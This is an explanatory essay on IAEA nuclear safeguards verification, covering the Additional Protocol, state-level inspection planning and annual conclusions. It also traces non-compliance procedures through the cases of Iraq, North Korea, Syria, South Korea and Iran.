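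Between 1991 and 1993, the agency's governing bodies confirmed this reading several times. In September 1991, just after South Africa concluded its safeguards agreement, they asked the Director General to verify the "correctness and completeness" of its inventory. In February 1992, the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities was under safeguards. A year later, inspectors found an anomaly that cast doubt on North Korea's first declaration, and the Board said that access to more information and locations was essential and urgent.

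Some states later argued that these decisions concerned individual countries, and that the duty to check completeness comes only from the Additional Protocol. Rockwood answers that South Africa and North Korea had essentially the same agreement as everyone else, and that the Board took these decisions before anyone had proposed a protocol. A narrower objection was that the agency may follow up signs of undeclared activity but may not look for them. Hans Blix, then Director General, had addressed that in 1995 with the story of a person who searches for a lost key under a street lamp, where the light is better, instead of where the key fell.

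The agency's secretariat began a reform project called Programme 93+2 at the end of 1993. Some of its measures needed no new authority. Under the most important of these, analysts would examine a state's nuclear activities as a whole instead of judging each plant separately. Other measures needed each state's consent, and these became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

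### Looking beyond the declared sites

A comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the agency the task of checking that a state's declaration is complete but few means of doing it. One is the special inspection, which the agency has to request when it already has reason for concern. Rockwood argues for the Additional Protocol on the grounds that it makes wider access routine, so inspectors can find signs of undeclared activity earlier.

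The protocol's longer declarations are useful even though a cheating state will leave its secret plant out of them. When a state reports on its mines, research and factories, and on the use of each building on its nuclear sites, analysts can compare its many statements with one another and with outside information. To hide a plant, the state has to keep all of them consistent. If a factory reports making fewer centrifuge parts than its purchases of special steel suggest, inspectors can ask why.

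The protocol allows wider visits, called complementary access. Inspectors can use them to check that a site has no undeclared material or to resolve a question about a declaration. They must still name the place they want to visit, and cannot search a country at large for something suspicious.

Inspectors can take environmental samples at the sites they visit. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory examines the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The proportions of isotopes in a single particle can show that uranium has been enriched, and particles are very difficult to remove from a building. According to Xinhua, the International Atomic Energy Agency collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025. When a laboratory finds particles, inspectors still have to work out where they came from, because particles can arrive on second-hand equipment from another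 country. If it finds none, that is evidence only about the places where inspectors took samples.

Satellite images can show new buildings, excavation, power lines and fences in places that inspectors cannot enter, and a series of images can show when construction began. But the images do not show what is happening under a roof, and a small centrifuge plant can look like an ordinary workshop. Analysts also read scientific papers, trade records and news reports, and receive information from other governments.

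The IAEA may use environmental sampling and satellite images even in a state without an Additional Protocol. But there it lacks the protocol's declarations to compare with the images, and it has no right to visit many of the places it notices in them. The agency says that without the protocol's measures, it cannot provide credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

The tools are most valuable where their blind spots differ. Satellites cannot see an underground programme, but its builders may have ordered equipment abroad. If they make everything at home, they need a factory, and a state that has signed the protocol must declare that factory or risk inspectors noticing the omission. All the tools could still miss a small, slow programme with no foreign suppliers and no link to a declared site.

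### One plan for each state

The IAEA's method for combining all this information and deciding where to look first has been controversial. Under this method, called the state-level concept, analysts consider a country as a whole and design an inspection plan for it, instead of applying the same checklist to every plant of a given type. The agency first used the term in its report for 2004, though it had been working this way since the 1990s.

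The analysts first list the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, which they call acquisition paths. Hibbs and colleagues give the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a hidden workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and extract the plutonium at another hidden site. The agency sets an objective for detecting each of the four steps. Inspectors can cover the plant and the reactor with their usual methods. For the hidden workshop and the extraction site, they rely on environmental samples from research facilities, published research and, where a protocol is in force, additional visits.

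Inspectors can expose the whole path by detecting any one step. Suppose two of the four steps take place at declared facilities, where inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting each one, and two at hidden sites, where the chance is 10%. If these chances are independent, the state has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 20%, chance of going undetected. If all four steps take place at hidden sites, that chance rises to about 66%. Inspecting declared plants therefore helps to detect a hidden programme, but only if the programme has to use those plants.

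The IAEA Director General's report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how staff now decide which paths deserve the most effort. They estimate how long the state would take to complete each path and classify it as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). Paths that are short or use separated plutonium, high-enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing get higher detection goals and more frequent checks.

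In 2012, Russia led several states in challenging the concept. They objected that the secretariat might make political and subjective judgements about countries, that nobody had defined what information counted as relevant, and that officials were introducing the system without the approval of the Board or the General Conference, the assembly of all member states. They were particularly concerned about information from other governments, since an intelligence service could use it to direct inspectors at a rival state. Rockwood found Russia's opposition surprising, because Russia had backed the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement of its own.

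The agency answered that it analyses what a state could do and does not judge what the state intends. It distinguishes between states by their agreements and the conclusion it has drawn about each, their nuclear industry, their national accounting system, the safeguards measures in use there, their cooperation, and its own experience in the country. In 2015, after two years of argument, the General Conference passed a resolution calling for the approach to stay strictly within existing agreements and for the agency to consult each state on its plan.

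The secretariat has since tried to leave less to individual analysts' judgment. It defined a model secret facility with standard processing times, with help from specialists from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and the United States. Two teams looking at similar industries should therefore reach similar estimates. By mid-2025, the IAEA had used the revised procedure for 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell.

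These changes answer much of the complaint about planning. A standard estimate of how long a path takes can be criticized on technical grounds, unlike an official's opinion of a government. But all 45 states already had the broader conclusion, so the agency has yet to apply the refined procedure to the countries where accusations of bias are most likely. Staff must also judge whether a foreign government's tip is credible and whether a state's explanation is good enough, which a table of processing times cannot settle. Hibbs and colleagues point out that the agency has not explained in detail how its country teams avoid error and bias in these assessments. They recommend publishing more about the process, including how the agency corroborates information from third parties, and see little in it that needs to stay secret.

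The alternative, a uniform checklist, is also biased because it sends inspectors where the declared material is. A country with many power reactors gets far more visits than one with a small declared industry, even if the second has a shorter secret path to a bomb. The agency was using roughly this system when it missed Iraq's programme.

### "All nuclear material" and "declared nuclear material"

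Each year, the agency uses its evaluations to draw a conclusion about every state under safeguards. A team assigned to the state assesses the information and writes a report. The director of the relevant division must approve the findings, and a departmental committee then makes recommendations to the Director General, who reports the conclusions to the Board.

To draw the broader conclusion, the agency must make three findings: no indication that anybody has diverted declared material, no indication of undeclared production or processing at declared places, and no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. If it has made the first two but not finished evaluating the third, it draws a narrower conclusion, in which the word "declared" replaces "all". The IAEA reached these conclusions for the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024:

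| Agreements in force | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation unfinished | 61 | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" |
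| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
| Agreements on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards "remained in peaceful activities" |
| Voluntary agreements of the five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards" |

According to Japan's atomic research agency, JAEA, one of the 15 states without a conclusion also had an Additional Protocol, which is why the 75 come from a group of 137. The 75 states for 2025 came from a group of 138, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026). The IAEA first drew the conclusion in its report for 1999, for two states, and had reached 70 by 2018. The number has grown little since then, although more states have brought the protocol into force.

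A state in the narrower group is not necessarily under suspicion. The list for 2023 included Haiti and the Marshall Islands, as well as Iraq, more than 30 years after the discovery of its programme. The European Union explained that Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025 because conditions beyond its control prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared. The agency found no cause for concern there. A government can't tell from the wording of the annual statement alone whether an evaluation is unfinished because of a war, a slow reply to a letter or a serious doubt.

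The 15 blank entries reflect a change in the agency's own standards. A small quantities protocol excuses a state with little or no nuclear material from most inspection procedures. Under the original 1974 text, the state did not have to send an initial report, and the agency had no right to verify anything there. For 2023, the agency still concluded that declared material in such states had remained in peaceful activities. For 2024, it drew no conclusion about them, because it had decided that finding no problem meant too little where it had no right to verify. The blank entries therefore do not imply that anything changed in those countries.

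The IAEA similarly drew no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, because it could not verify the material.

The broader conclusion requires a larger inference than its wording suggests, because it goes from finding "no indication" in a search to saying that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" across a whole country, including the places nobody searched. In 2002, the agency told the Board that every safeguards conclusion is subject to uncertainty, and Hibbs and colleagues suggest repeating this in the annual reports. The warning is worth adding because the conclusion comes without a probability and readers can easily mistake it for a fact.

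The broader conclusion allows the agency to relax its checks on declared material. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium, where one inspection a year could replace four once the agency is satisfied that the state has no undeclared reprocessing. In 2024, the agency applied these lighter arrangements, called integrated safeguards, in 71 of the 75 states. Japan has received the broader conclusion for every year since 2003, the year it acknowledged the gap in Tokai's plutonium accounts.

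### Iraq asked to prove a negative

In November 2002, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give a full account of its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Inspectors returned after nearly four years away, with the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq answered that it had no banned weapons left. The US government did not believe this and treated gaps in Iraq's records as signs of concealment.

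Iraq said it had destroyed many of its old weapons years earlier without inspectors present, and it could not fully document the destruction. A state that has destroyed its weapons but kept poor records leaves the same gaps as a state that is hiding them. More documents from Iraq might have helped, but its critics could have dismissed any document as a forgery and responded to any empty building by saying the weapons were somewhere else.

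The IAEA handled the nuclear part of the search. As Rockwood recounts, it told the Security Council in 2003 that it could not prove a negative, even with the powers the Council had granted. It could look for indications that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and when it found none, it concluded with a high degree of confidence that Iraq had not done so. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their later searches also found no revived programme.

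The agency was right, but this is weaker evidence for its methods than it seems, because inspectors who could detect nothing would also have reported finding nothing and been right. The better reason to trust the result is that inspectors had wide access, knew the old programme well and could follow up specific allegations, so a large hidden effort would have had to go undetected despite all three.

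The same search, having found nothing, could persuade one government and not another. A government that saw a 10% chance that Iraq had a programme, and thought inspectors would find such a programme half the time, should have lowered its estimate to about 5%. One that began at 90% should still have been at 82%. If that government thought Iraq hid things so well that a search had only a 10% chance of success, its estimate should have fallen only to 89%. Iraq had run a secret programme before and inspectors had missed it, which encouraged both of the more pessimistic assumptions.

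For someone in that position, almost nothing short of a discovery could change the policy. Governments can guard against this by agreeing, before the search starts, how much access inspectors need and how much a clean result should count if they get it. Demanding that a state prove it has nothing sets no such standard, and even an honest state cannot meet that demand.

### Enough warning to act

American officials faced a similar problem when they defended the INF Treaty in the Senate in 1988, because critics could always point out that the Soviet Union might hide a few missiles. Secretary of State George Shultz, like Paul Nitze, argued that verification was "effective" if it could detect significant violations early enough to respond.

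The standard leaves governments to decide which violations matter, and a government that wants to preserve a treaty may be tempted to call an awkward discovery insignificant. Which violations matter also depends on the weapon. A few extra missiles would have changed little between two countries that already had thousands of warheads, but a state's first nuclear bomb matters a great deal, so nuclear safeguards inspectors have far less room to overlook small violations.

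Inspectors may still find a secret programme in time for other governments to respond. Suppose again that each year's checks have a 50% chance of finding it, and that governments need a year to respond effectively. If the programme takes five years to produce a bomb, inspectors have four years to find it and a 94% chance of doing so. That chance falls to 78% if one programme in five is undetectable, as in the earlier example. If the programme takes only two years, inspectors have one year and a 50% chance. The IAEA therefore has good reason to concentrate on the shortest paths to a bomb.

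More intensive inspections can raise those figures, but so can a faster response from governments, which inspectors don't control. If governments needed two years to agree on a response, inspectors would still have an 88% chance of finding the five-year programme in time. They would have no chance with the two-year programme, since finding it even at the start of the second year would leave only one year to respond.

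## What turns a discrepancy into a formal accusation?

Other governments cannot respond to a secret programme until they know about it, and the official process for informing them is slow. Most discrepancies do not get far in that process. Hans Blix told the Security Council in April 1993 that states make many mistakes in their reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up (IAEA, 1993).

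Carlson (2022), in *Reflections on the meaning of "diversion" and "non-compliance"*, uses "discrepancy" for an inconsistency that is easy to resolve. An anomaly is more serious, because it could indicate that a state has diverted material or misused a plant, or it could prevent the agency from drawing its conclusions. An anomaly that nobody can explain may pass through seven stages:

| Stage | Who decides | What the decision requires | What the state can do |
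|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Inspectors and analysts | A mismatch that could indicate diversion, misuse of a plant or hidden activity | Correct a mistake in its reports |
| Request for clarification | The agency's staff | An anomaly that the state's reports do not explain | Supply records and explanations, or delay |
| Re-measurement or extra access | The agency's staff, but the state must agree to visits beyond their normal rights | An explanation that does not fit the evidence | Invite inspectors in, or restrict what they see |
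| Special inspection | The Director General, who requests it | Information too poor for the agency to do its job | Agree, propose conditions, dispute the need, or refuse |
| Report to the Board | The Director General | A serious anomaly that remains open, or a refusal | Argue its case before the Board |
| Non-compliance finding | The Board, by majority vote if necessary | A serious breach, or the agency's inability to rule out diversion | Offer reassurance before the vote |
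| Referral to the Security Council | The Board | A non-compliance finding, or the agency's inability to rule out diversion | Remedy the breach, or seek support among Council members |

Outsiders seldom hear about the early stages because the agency has to keep what it learns in a country confidential. It is allowed to give the Board only as much detail as the work requires.

### What the clauses allow

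INFCIRC/153 is the IAEA's model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements. Paragraph 73 allows the agency to make special inspections, which go beyond the routine number of visits or the routine places. The agency may make one to check a special report, which a state must send if, for example, it thinks it may have lost nuclear material. The agency may also make one if it considers the state's information, including its explanations, "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". It does not need evidence of a bomb.

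Before a special inspection, paragraph 77 requires the agency and the state to consult, and inspectors may go to additional places only "in agreement with the State". A state that disputes the need for a visit can take the question to the Board and then to arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Each step can take up to 30 days, so a state could spend two months just forming the tribunal. By comparison, the agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days.

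Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand that the state take an action without delay, even during arbitration, if the Board decides, on a report from the Director General, that the action is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted material.

Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that all the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The Board doesn't have to find that the state diverted anything. It must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration.

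Carlson explains this wording using a review of the negotiations that American participants compiled in 1984. The drafters doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion, since inspectors were far more likely to find suspicious signs than a weapon. If the Board had to wait for proof, a state could protect itself by keeping inspectors out. But the drafters also wanted to protect states from accusations over trivial matters, so the Board must hear the state first. Carlson adds that the Board cannot infer diversion from ignorance alone. To conclude that a state has diverted material, it needs evidence that makes diversion more likely than not.

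Refusal can therefore be a trigger by itself. Carlson argues that a state that blocks a special inspection, or ignores a demand under paragraph 18, breaks the agreement so seriously that the Board can find non-compliance without deciding whether diversion occurred. Unlike the demand that Iraq prove it had no weapons, this is a demand an honest state can meet, because the agency asks to see a particular place or document and the state can show it. If there is a real obstacle, such as a safety problem at a site, the model requires the state and the agency to agree promptly on another way for inspectors to do their work. As of 2022, no state had used this provision.

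Lawyers disagree about how much choice the Board has. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, whereas under paragraph 19 it "may". Carlson reads "may" as giving the Board an extra power for cases without proof, not as permission to keep a finding to itself. The negotiating history supports him, but the disagreement matters less in practice because the duty to report applies only to non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred". The Board can therefore avoid reporting a state by declining to make that finding. The Statute also sets no deadline for reporting. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but, according to The Express Tribune (2026), ordered the report to the Security Council only in September 2026.

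The agency has few penalties of its own. If a state fails to correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These penalties would do little to deter a government willing to pay for a bomb, so the accusation depends on the Security Council for its force.

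### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. The next month it sent the IAEA its initial report, which was supposed to list all its nuclear material. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea declared some plutonium and said it had extracted all of it from its experimental reactor's fuel in a single campaign in 1990. It did this in a nearly complete reprocessing plant at Nyongbyon, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. When Blix visited in May 1992, he heard that engineers had gone from separating a few grams in the 1970s to building this large plant, without a pilot plant in between.

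Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste. Reprocessing leaves traces of plutonium in the waste, and these traces should have the same mix of isotopes as the plutonium extracted from the same fuel. By July, inspectors had found that the two did not match, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the samples to two gloves from different pairs. The analysis also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times rather than once. But it could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, so the agency did not know whether it was looking for laboratory leftovers or enough plutonium for a bomb.

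The missing waste was easier to look for than the missing plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A third party had given the agency information about places at Nyongbyon that might hold such waste. In September 1992, North Korea let two officials into a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment there. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, which was now hidden by landscaping. Other pictures showed a second site being covered with earth that autumn, with its road removed and trees planted on top. Its layout closely resembled that of a waste store inspectors knew from Iraq. The officials also visited another site in September, but stopped investigating it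 once they saw that it was unrelated to nuclear work.

Blix first asked North Korea's atomic energy minister, at a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, to let officials visit the two suspected waste sites and take samples. He based the request on the minister's earlier invitation to see any site. He thought North Korea would find this easier to accept than a special inspection, which the agency had never requested for an undeclared site. The minister said that taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit but did not refuse.

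North Korea refused the visits in January, objecting that the sites were military and that the agency was using a third party's information. The agency replied that its doubts came from its own samples, and that it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. It also rejected the military exemption, which would have let a state close a building to inspectors by moving soldiers into it, but offered to arrange the visits in a way that protected legitimate secrets.

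On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested access to the two sites and to more information under the special inspection clauses. On 25 February, after seeing the satellite pictures in a closed session, the Board declared the access essential and urgent and asked Blix to report back within a month. North Korea answered on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during a US-South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency pointed out that withdrawal required three months' notice and that the safeguards agreement remained in force until then. The Board repeated its demand on 18 March, and Blix warned North Korea the next day that he would have to report non-compliance if it did not let inspectors in.

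On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found, under paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and it referred both findings to the Security Council. The breaches Blix had reported all concerned cooperation and access. In November 1993, he was still stressing that the agency had not claimed that North Korea was diverting material to weapons (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

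The formal request in February shifted the dispute from isotopes to whether inspectors could enter two sites. North Korea had been able to keep offering new explanations for the isotopes that few governments could judge, but every member of the Board could see that the inspectors could not get in.

But the accusation did not get inspectors into the sites. According to the IAEA's history of the case, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. It then let inspectors do little more than maintain seals and cameras. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented them from working out the fuel's history, which might have shown whether North Korea had removed earlier fuel. The Board cut off most technical assistance in June, and North Korea left the agency three days later. An agreement with the United States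 that October froze the declared plants under IAEA monitoring, but the agency never managed to verify the initial report, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002.

### Syria and South Korea

Syria also kept inspectors out, but the Board accused it of failing to declare a reactor. After Israel bombed the building at Dair Alzour in September 2007, inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008. Syria then refused to discuss the nature of the site in any substance, according to the Board's resolution (IAEA, 2011). World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor* (2011) noted that Syria maintained the building had been military and non-nuclear.

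The agency could have requested a special inspection but never did. The new Director General, Yukiya Amano, built a case without one. Hibbs (2011) describes how Amano evaluated American intelligence, found public data that appeared to support it, and then agreed that the building had been a secret reactor. In June 2011 the Board voted by nearly three to one to find Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare the reactor and supply its design. The finding was based on evidence that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

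The finding against Syria was bolder than the one against North Korea, because the Board committed itself to a claim about a building that had been destroyed by bombing almost four years earlier. North Korea's refusal had been enough for a finding, so the Board had not needed to decide whether the country was hiding plutonium. China and Russia voted against the Syria resolution, and Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* pointed out that both could veto any action in the Security Council.

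The claim was correct. After President Assad's government fell in late 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they confirmed Syria had been building a reactor and found around 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly made into reactor fuel. That is more than seven times the amount of natural uranium that a state may ask the agency to exempt from safeguards. Rafael Grossi, the present Director General, said the reactor was almost complete and of a type well suited to producing material for weapons, but he would not judge what the former government had intended. In September 2026 the Board declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, and no state objected, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026).

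A change of government, not the Board's finding, opened the sites. Until then, the uranium had stayed outside safeguards, for much of the time in a country at war. The finding still had some value, because a new government that wanted better relations abroad had a specific accusation to resolve, and inspectors had a list of questions ready. *Syria*, the British statement to the Board (Farrey, 2026), defended keeping the case on the agenda for all those years.

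A serious breach can end without a formal accusation, as happened with South Korea. In 2004 the agency reported that South Korean scientists had enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium in undeclared experiments. The Board considered the breaches very serious but made no finding of non-compliance, and it treated undeclared activities in Egypt the same way a few years later.

Carlson defends the distinction. He would start by presuming that an undeclared activity may be part of a plan to divert material, and would require the state to show otherwise. The Board should then consider the quantity and quality of the material, whether the work would fit a path to a bomb, and any sign of weapons research. An undeclared enrichment plant would be very hard to explain away. A few laboratory experiments might result from poor training or a weak regulator, and Carlson found both problems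 in South Korea and Egypt.

This is a reasonable test, but the Board has never adopted it or any other definition of non-compliance. Libya, which had given up its weapons programme voluntarily, received a finding of non-compliance in 2004, and South Korea did not. The difference in scale could explain this, since Libya had been trying to build a bomb, but so could South Korea's friendly relations with many of the governments voting. Without published criteria, an outsider cannot tell which consideration decided the matter, and a government that the Board does accuse can say it was singled out.

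### Why special inspections are so rare

The agency has used the special inspection procedure only twice, in Romania in 1992, where a new government invited it in, and in North Korea. This is partly because inspectors often have easier ways to get access. A state with nothing to hide will usually agree to an informal visit, as Blix hoped North Korea would, and where an Additional Protocol is in force, inspectors can use complementary access instead. Special inspections are therefore left mainly for states that have already refused everything else, and those states are the most likely to refuse again.

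A request is also risky for the Director General. It has to name a place, and if inspectors find nothing there, the state can present the visit as proof of its innocence and of the agency's bias. The location often comes from a foreign intelligence service, which makes the charge of bias easier to believe. If the state refuses, the Board has to respond or show that a refusal has no consequences. In Syria's case, the building was already rubble, and a special inspection might have produced little except another refusal.

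The North Korean case made special inspections look even more dangerous, because the agency's request came about a month before North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. Keeping special inspections for extreme cases has made this worse, because any government that receives a request will assume that the agency suspects it of building a bomb. A request would not amount to an accusation if the agency made one every few years over ordinary gaps in its knowledge, as paragraph 73 allows. A Director General who wanted to make such requests routine would need a cooperative state to accept the first one, and few governments would want the publicity.

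### Should the triggers be automatic?

Automatic triggers would prevent the Board from sparing a friendly state or waiting years to accuse a hostile one. How well they would work depends on what sets them off.

When it finds a measurement discrepancy, the agency needs the freedom to ask questions before it accuses anyone. Suppose it had to refer a state to the Security Council whenever a plant's annual MUF exceeded the alarm level. If there were 100 plants like the eight-tonne reprocessing plant described earlier, 99 of them with no diversion, a false-alarm probability of 5% would produce about five false referrals a year. If the remaining plant were losing 80 kg of plutonium a year to a secret programme, it would trigger a referral in only about one year in four. Roughly 19 out of 20 referrals would therefore be false, and the Security Council would soon stop taking them seriously. Bookkeeping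 errors would create crises, and operators would have a strong incentive to manipulate their figures.

Unlike a measured discrepancy, a refusal of access cannot result from measurement error, and an honest state can avoid the trigger by granting access. An automatic rule would still have to define refusal, because a state can grant partial access, as North Korea did when it let officials into only the above-ground part of the suspicious building. A useful rule would specify which rooms inspectors could enter, whether they could take samples and how long the state had to comply, with an exception for real safety problems.

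Pierre Goldschmidt, who once headed the agency's Department of Safeguards, also wants to make the later stages more predictable. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, he favours generic Security Council resolutions, agreed before governments know which state will next be found non-compliant. States in good standing would lose nothing by them. He recognises that such resolutions require a clear understanding of what counts as non-compliance, which the Board lacks. Governments on the Board might also become more reluctant to make a finding if they knew it would lead directly to consequences they could not control. Similarly, a Director General might put off requesting a special inspection if every refusal led automatically to a referral. Some of the discretion would then move to an earlier and less public stage.

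A fixed deadline for access would carry less of this risk than automatic punishment, since the Board would still decide what to do when the deadline passed. The Board set one for North Korea in February 1993 and got its answer within five weeks. With Syria, it let three years pass between the only visit to the site and the finding. Paragraph 18 already lets the Board demand prompt access, but a majority of its members must agree each time.

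## Did the triggers work in Iran?

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. Since 2002, its dispute with the IAEA has gone through almost every stage of escalation between an anomaly and the Security Council, some of them twice. Inspectors and foreign intelligence services detected much of what Iran hid, though often late. Governments were much less successful at getting Iran to change its behavior.

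### Four years from disclosure to sanctions

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that the government was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Natanz turned out to be an enrichment plant. Keeping the plant secret was not clearly a breach, because the rule that then applied required Iran to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before the first nuclear material was due to arrive.

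Inspectors who went to Iran in 2003 found breaches. Iran had imported natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it, and had used some of it to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The inspectors' samples also contained particles of high-enriched uranium, which seemed the most alarming discovery. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 Pakistan supplied similar parts for comparison, and the results largely supported Iran's account.

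The Board was slow to make a formal accusation. Iran was negotiating with France, Germany and the United Kingdom, had suspended enrichment, and began applying the Additional Protocol in December 2003 without ratifying it. The Board found Iran in non-compliance only in September 2005, after the talks had faltered, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran stopped applying the protocol that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not comply. The first sanctions came in December 2006, more than four years after the exiles' announcement. By then Iran was already enriching uranium at Natanz.

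The sanctions damaged the economy and gave Iran a reason to negotiate, but they did not stop the programme. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Some were in a second plant, under a mountain at Fordow. American, British and French leaders had exposed the plant in 2009, days after Iran admitted its existence to the agency.

### What the 2015 deal added

In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. In exchange for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed that for 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. That much gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity. American officials calculated that under the agreement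 Iran would need about a year to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

Such a low limit gives early warning. When Iran first exceeded it, in July 2019, inspectors measured 205 kg of uranium, about two kilograms over the limit, and the agency promptly reported the excess.

The agency also monitored parts of the programme continuously. Instruments at Natanz measured the enrichment level of the gas as it flowed. Inspectors tracked uranium ore concentrate and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts, neither of which they could do under ordinary safeguards. A hidden enrichment plant needs both uranium and centrifuges, so Iran would have had to divert each from a monitored supply or build a second supply in secret.

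The deal set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes over access to suspected undeclared sites. Once the agency requested access, it and Iran had 14 days to reach an agreement. If they failed, a joint commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five of the commission's eight votes were enough, so the four Western governments and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. This process was much faster than arbitration under the standard safeguards agreement, but critics objected that 24 days was still long enough for Iran to empty a laboratory.

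The deal's penalty, known as snapback, was designed to get around the veto in the Security Council. If any party to the deal complained of significant non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but not the return of the sanctions. Pierre Goldschmidt had wanted penalties that governments agreed on in advance, and snapback came close, although one government still had to start the process. The provision was due to expire in October 2025.

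### Uranium at undeclared sites

In 2018 Israeli agents removed an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. The next year the IAEA began asking Iran about possible undeclared material and activities, eventually at four locations. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at Turquzabad in 2019, and at Varamin and a place the agency calls Marivan in 2020 (IAEA, 2025). The agency saw no point in taking samples at the fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had levelled it so thoroughly years earlier.

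Access to Varamin and Marivan took about seven months. The agency asked in January 2020, the Board called on Iran to cooperate in June, and Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, dates the agreement to 26 August. The agency relied on the Additional Protocol for these visits, not on the 24-day procedure. That procedure had become harder to use after the United States left the deal in 2018, because the remaining Western members had only four votes and would have needed Russia or China to vote with them.

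The particles were still detectable after the delay, which partly answers the criticism of the 24-day limit. But with more time, a state can bulldoze a site before inspectors arrive, as Iran did at Lavisan-Shian.

Iran attributed the contamination to sabotage, but the agency did not find Iran's explanations technically credible. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a comprehensive assessment sent to the Board that May, Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, noted in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) that the agency had for the first time directly linked the four sites to nuclear material missing from Iran's accounts.

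The inspectors did this detective work some 20 years after the activity. Exiles had pointed to Natanz and Western intelligence services to Fordow, and the archive that Israel stole from Iran helped direct the later questions. In each case the inspectors were much better at confirming a lead than at finding one.

### How the agency lost track of the programme

The United States restored its own sanctions after leaving the deal, even though the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the agency's access to its centrifuge workshops. Iran left some cameras running but withheld the recordings. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes how Iran later removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the deal.

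Iran also stopped following the rule that requires a state to submit a plant's design as soon as it decides to build the plant. It went back to the 180-day rule that had applied when the exiles exposed Natanz.

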